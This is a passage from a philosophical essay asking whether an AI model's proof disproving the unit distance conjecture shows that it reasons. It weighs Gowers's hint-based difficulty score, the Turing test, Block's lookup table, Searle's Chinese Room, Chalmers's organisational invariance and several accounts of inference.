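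Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation, but he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. Since an expert could also try every possible hint, he proposed a score of roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs after receiving them. Hints of 10 bits add 1,024 to the score, and 20 bits add about a million. Gowers guessed that the unit distance proof needs fairly short hints, starting with "look for a counterexample", but he expected AI to solve problems whose solutions would be harder to explain away.

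Gowers's score measures how much there was to find, so a low score would not mean that the model found it without reasoning. The proof can't show whether the model reasoned either, because a valid proof is valid whatever produced it. A program that generated and checked every possible text would eventually print the same proof, and few people would say that it had reasoned. The model cannot have worked that way, because a text of 5,000 characters drawn from 50 symbols has about 10^8,495 possible versions. It must have searched selectively, as the Logic Theorist did, but whether selective search counts as reasoning depends on what reasoning requires.

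### Turing's game and Block's table

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now called the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot do so reliably. Millière and Buckner report that leading language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

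Turing recognised that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the imitation game. This did not trouble him, because he thought winning would be enough to show that a machine could think. Losing is therefore not evidence that a machine cannot think. For example, a machine might lose by correctly solving an 80-year-old geometry problem, because the judge might well guess that the answer came from a machine.

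Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, defends the test as a measure of whether we are willing to treat a machine's output as we would a person's. He argues that this matters more than what intelligence really is. He may be right about the social effects of language models, since people act on what the models write whether or not the models are intelligent. But he also distinguishes being intelligent from being judged intelligent, and only the second depends on the judge.

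In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defended "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every possible situation even if only one of them is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could pass the test, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers belonged to the people who wrote the conversations.

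The table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, an exchange of 100 words has 10,000^100 = 10^400 possible versions, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The table needs fewer entries than that, because most of these versions are nonsense and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. But if the judge supplies 50 of the words and has 100 sensible choices for each, the table still needs 100^50 = 10^100 entries.

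Block replied that he was asking what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be conceivable. This is a fair answer if the aim is to define intelligence, but in practice the size of the table matters. A machine that fits in a building cannot hold a long, open conversation by looking up all its replies, so good conversation is evidence of some other process. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion differently, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This objection succeeds only if there is a fault in behaviour that Block stipulates to be just like an intelligent person's.

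Language models are not tables of this kind. As Millière and Buckner point out, the models produce text that is not in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But it would be easy to build a table with a single entry, a program that prints OpenAI's proof whenever it receives OpenAI's prompt. The proof would be just as valid, but the program would have done no reasoning. The program and the model are weakly equivalent on this one task, so to tell whether the model reasoned, we need to know how it produced its answer.

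### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running even the right program cannot by itself produce understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He identifies the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other symbols, which are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the program would do, yet he does not understand any Chinese.

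He could run OpenAI's model in the same way. With the model's matrices and enough paper, he could multiply and add until he had written out the unit distance proof, without learning that it was about points in a plane. A model the size of Centaur requires about 140 billion multiplications and additions per token, so at one per second he would need more than 4,400 years for each token.

The most common response, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room. He does the job of a processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of rules, records and worker. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one head could contain two sets of abilities. If we asked him in English what the last message was about, he would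 have no idea, but if we asked in Chinese, we would get a sensible answer. They think Searle begs the question by consulting only the English speaker.

Others propose connecting the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have some relation to the things they stand for. Searle replied that the signals from a camera would reach him as more symbols. A third proposal is a program that simulates a Chinese speaker's neurons one by one. Searle imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like those neurons, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. People who accept the systems reply don't find this obvious. Rapaport notes that a human brain can also sound incapable of meaning if we describe it only as firing neurons.

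Searle's argument is about understanding, but a reasoner may not need to understand what its symbols stand for. Newell and Simon's student clearly reasoned about which rule to apply next without knowing that he was working with logical symbols. However, he understood his goal and chose his own moves, while the man in Searle's room does neither. If anything in the room selects steps because they lead towards a proof, it is the process the man carries out, so the example leaves open whether that process is reasoning.

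### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also objected to confusing a simulation with the thing it simulates. He wrote that we should not expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulation of a rainstorm to make us wet.

But some simulations do what they simulate. A phone app that simulates a pocket calculator works out that 12 × 13 is 156. We can also enter other numbers and get their product, which we couldn't do with a film of somebody using a calculator. A simulated chess player can checkmate a real opponent. So Searle's comparison with simulated rain works only if reasoning is more like rain than like multiplication.

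Searle answered this too, arguing in later work that even an ordinary calculator does not calculate in its own right. It switches voltages, and people interpret the results as numbers. On this view the app is as good as the calculator, but neither does what a person does when multiplying. The dispute is then whether anything in a machine can mean something without a person to interpret it.

David Chalmers offers a general way to tell the two kinds of case apart. A system's causal organisation is the pattern of influence among its parts, which we describe by listing the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Two systems can have the same causal organisation even if one consists of neurons and the other of silicon chips. A property is an "organisational invariant" if it survives every change that keeps this pattern. Simulating a property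 produces a real instance of it only if the property is an organisational invariant.

Flying is not an invariant, because a parked aeroplane has the same internal organisation as a flying one. Digestion isn't one either, because metal parts that affected one another as the parts of a stomach do would not break down food. Nor is being wet, which requires water. But detecting when exactly one of two inputs is 1 is an invariant. If people passing numbered cards replaced the components of the small network that does this, and kept the same pattern of influence, the group would detect it too.

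Chalmers argues that most mental properties are invariants, because what makes something a belief or an act of learning is largely its causal role. He excepts properties that depend partly on the surroundings, such as knowing that it is raining. For consciousness he uses a separate argument, in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. The person's behaviour and judgements stay the same throughout, so if their experience faded, they would not notice at all. Chalmers finds this implausible.

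If Chalmers is right about reasoning, an exact simulation of a reasoning brain would reason. This would answer the objection that a computer can't reason because it only manipulates numbers. It would also explain why Block's table doesn't reason. The table behaves like a person but is organised completely differently, with one retrieval where a person has many interacting states.

However, a language model does not simulate a brain. Its training makes its output resemble human text but does not copy the pattern of causes in anyone's brain. Chalmers's argument therefore does not establish that OpenAI's model reasons. To establish that, we have to know which patterns of causes count as reasoning and whether the model has one of them.

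### What reasoning requires

Millière and Buckner compare the requirements for reasoning that philosophers have proposed, which vary in strictness. One of the strictest is Paul Boghossian's "Taking Condition", under which a person infers a conclusion only if they take the premises to support it and draw it for that reason. A person who hears rain and thinks of tea has moved from one thought to another but has not inferred anything.

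This condition has a well-known difficulty, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If taking A and B to support C means also believing that A and B support C, the reasoner seems to need another inference to get from A, B and this belief to C. That inference requires yet another belief, and so on without end. So taking must be something simpler than a further belief, perhaps a way of following a rule. The simpler taking is, the harder it is to be sure that a machine cannot do it.

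The model's original answer contains sentences such as "Hence this quotient is infinite", which follows a calculation that a certain count is below a limit. The word "hence" marks the calculation as the reason for the conclusion, but a model can learn to write "hence" in the right places, and written steps are not a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer. A better test would be to change the earlier text so that the count exceeds the limit. If the model draws its conclusion because of the calculation, it should then no longer conclude that the quotient is infinite.

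To meet Boghossian's condition, a reasoner must also have beliefs, and the evidence that language models have them is weak. Researchers have trained probes to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Millière and Buckner report that such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they had been trained on. The probes had probably detected something that tends to accompany true statements rather than truth itself. Their failure does not prove that the models have no beliefs, but until better evidence exists, we cannot say that OpenAI's model meets Boghossian's condition.

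Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a different standard, which doesn't require the reasoner to appreciate its reasons. Under their account a "bare inferential transition" has three features:

- It works in the same way whatever the statements are about.
- It operates on representations with parts, arranged as words are in a sentence.
- It follows a logical rule that leads from truths to truths.

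Inferring "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" is an example because the inference works whatever P and Q stand for, whereas completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words. The Logic Theorist meets this standard easily.

The sentences of the unit distance proof have the right structure, and each follows from earlier ones. But the account concerns the process that produced them, which consists of operations on vectors. Small networks can learn to track variables whatever their names and values, so networks of this type can have at least the first feature. Millière and Buckner think it is still open whether the networks' vectors have enough sentence-like structure for the second. They also cite evidence that language models form a general mechanism for syllogisms, which knowledge of the subject can override. Researchers would have to examine the activations of OpenAI's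 model to find out whether it has such a mechanism, because the proof would look the same either way.

Cameron Buckner's own account is more inclusive, because he wants it to cover animals without language. An animal may draw practical inferences without needing sentences or logic, by judging how similar a new situation is to familiar ones and following rules of thumb that suit its environment. To reason in this sense, a language model would have to apply procedures that depend on the structure of a problem and also work on new problems, rather than only reproduce memorised responses.

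The unit distance proof is good evidence that the model meets this lower standard. The model combined theorems about number systems with a geometry problem in a new way, and it had to balance the number of primes against H for the argument to work. Subbarao Kambhampati would explain this as "approximate retrieval" of pieces from the training data. The model did use known pieces, as most mathematicians do, but it had to fit them together to satisfy conditions particular to this problem. The more of this fitting "approximate retrieval" includes, the closer his explanation comes to Buckner's account of reasoning.

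In 1976, according to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned that a programmer who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. He recommended calling it something like "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. If we gave "chain of thought" a neutral name too, we would lose the label as evidence of reasoning but still have the new proof.

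### Reasoning by imitation

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie argue that imitating a person who thinks aloud can be a form of reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. Reasoning models write out steps as a person might, test them, correct some and use the results. Kempt and Lavie conclude that these models are no longer well described as "stochastic parrots", a phrase for systems that recombine words by probability without understanding them.

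They point out that people also learn to reason partly by imitation. Children copy the reasoning of others before they grasp its principles, and adults use shortcuts they could not justify. A student can use the quadratic formula correctly for years without knowing why it works. If we say the student reasons, a lack of deeper understanding cannot by itself disqualify a machine.

The weak point is the claim that reasoning can be purely behavioural. Block's table also solves problems, and its behaviour could include written steps and corrections. Kempt and Lavie can exclude it by saying that it produces nothing new, or that it doesn't use its earlier output to work out what comes next. But these are facts about how the machine works, so their definition needs a condition on the process. For reasoning models, it matters whether the steps they write contribute to their answers.

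Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning has limits, and think the models lack common sense and a connection between their words and experience of the world. This makes the models brittle: a small change to a question can cause a mistake, and one wrong step can ruin the rest of the reasoning. Millière and Buckner give the example of models that solved advanced mathematics problems but failed on variations of the trick question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. Such failures are evidence that a model's procedures are less general than its successes suggest, but they do not prove that it never reasons, since people fall for trick questions too.

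The lack of experience may matter less in mathematics, where a conclusion only has to follow from the axioms and earlier theorems. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that systems which learn only from data cannot form causal expectations about the world, and Kempt and Lavie infer from this that such systems could not achieve strict deduction. But the unit distance proof is a strict deduction, and Lean has checked it. The argument may still apply to questions about physical events, where a model has to judge whether its premises are true.

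### Reasoning unlike a person

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". This combines two claims, that the model reasons and that it does so in a human way, and either could be true without the other.

People can reason by different processes. Someone who multiplies by repeated addition and someone who uses partial products are both reasoning, although neither would be a good model of the other.

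Some machines differ much more from people. Many theorem-proving programs start by assuming that the theorem is false. They rewrite this assumption and the axioms as "or" statements, then combine these in pairs until they reach a contradiction. From "P or Q" and "not-P or R", for example, the program derives "Q or R". It may do this millions of times, storing every statement exactly, which no person could do. These programs meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard for inference, but they would be very poor models of how people prove theorems.

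Some models of human reasoning do not themselves reason. Even if Costello and Watts's account of how people misjudge Linda is entirely correct, a spreadsheet that applies their formula does not recall any cases or consider whether Linda is a bank teller. It multiplies and adds to describe the result of a human process without carrying out that process.

Rapaport similarly distinguishes three kinds of AI research. The first aims to extend what computers can do by any effective means, the second investigates how much of thinking a computer could carry out, and the third builds programs as theories of how people think. He places language models in the first two but not the third, because their developers have made little attempt to have them handle language as people do.

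So the differences between OpenAI's model and a mathematician are not evidence that the model didn't reason. It was trained on far more mathematics than any person has read, and it can pursue unpromising ideas without fatigue or career worries. Shankar called the result "a very 'human' proof", but this describes the written argument, and a very different process could produce a similar one.

A model's resemblance to people can be evidence that it is not reasoning. Consider the argument "All mammals breathe. Dogs breathe. So dogs are mammals." The conclusion is true but does not follow, because replacing dogs with birds gives true premises and a false conclusion. People accept such arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models did the same. This bias makes the models better at predicting human answers, but on Quilty-Dunn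 and Mandelbaum's account it is a sign that neither the models nor the people were applying a logical rule in those cases.
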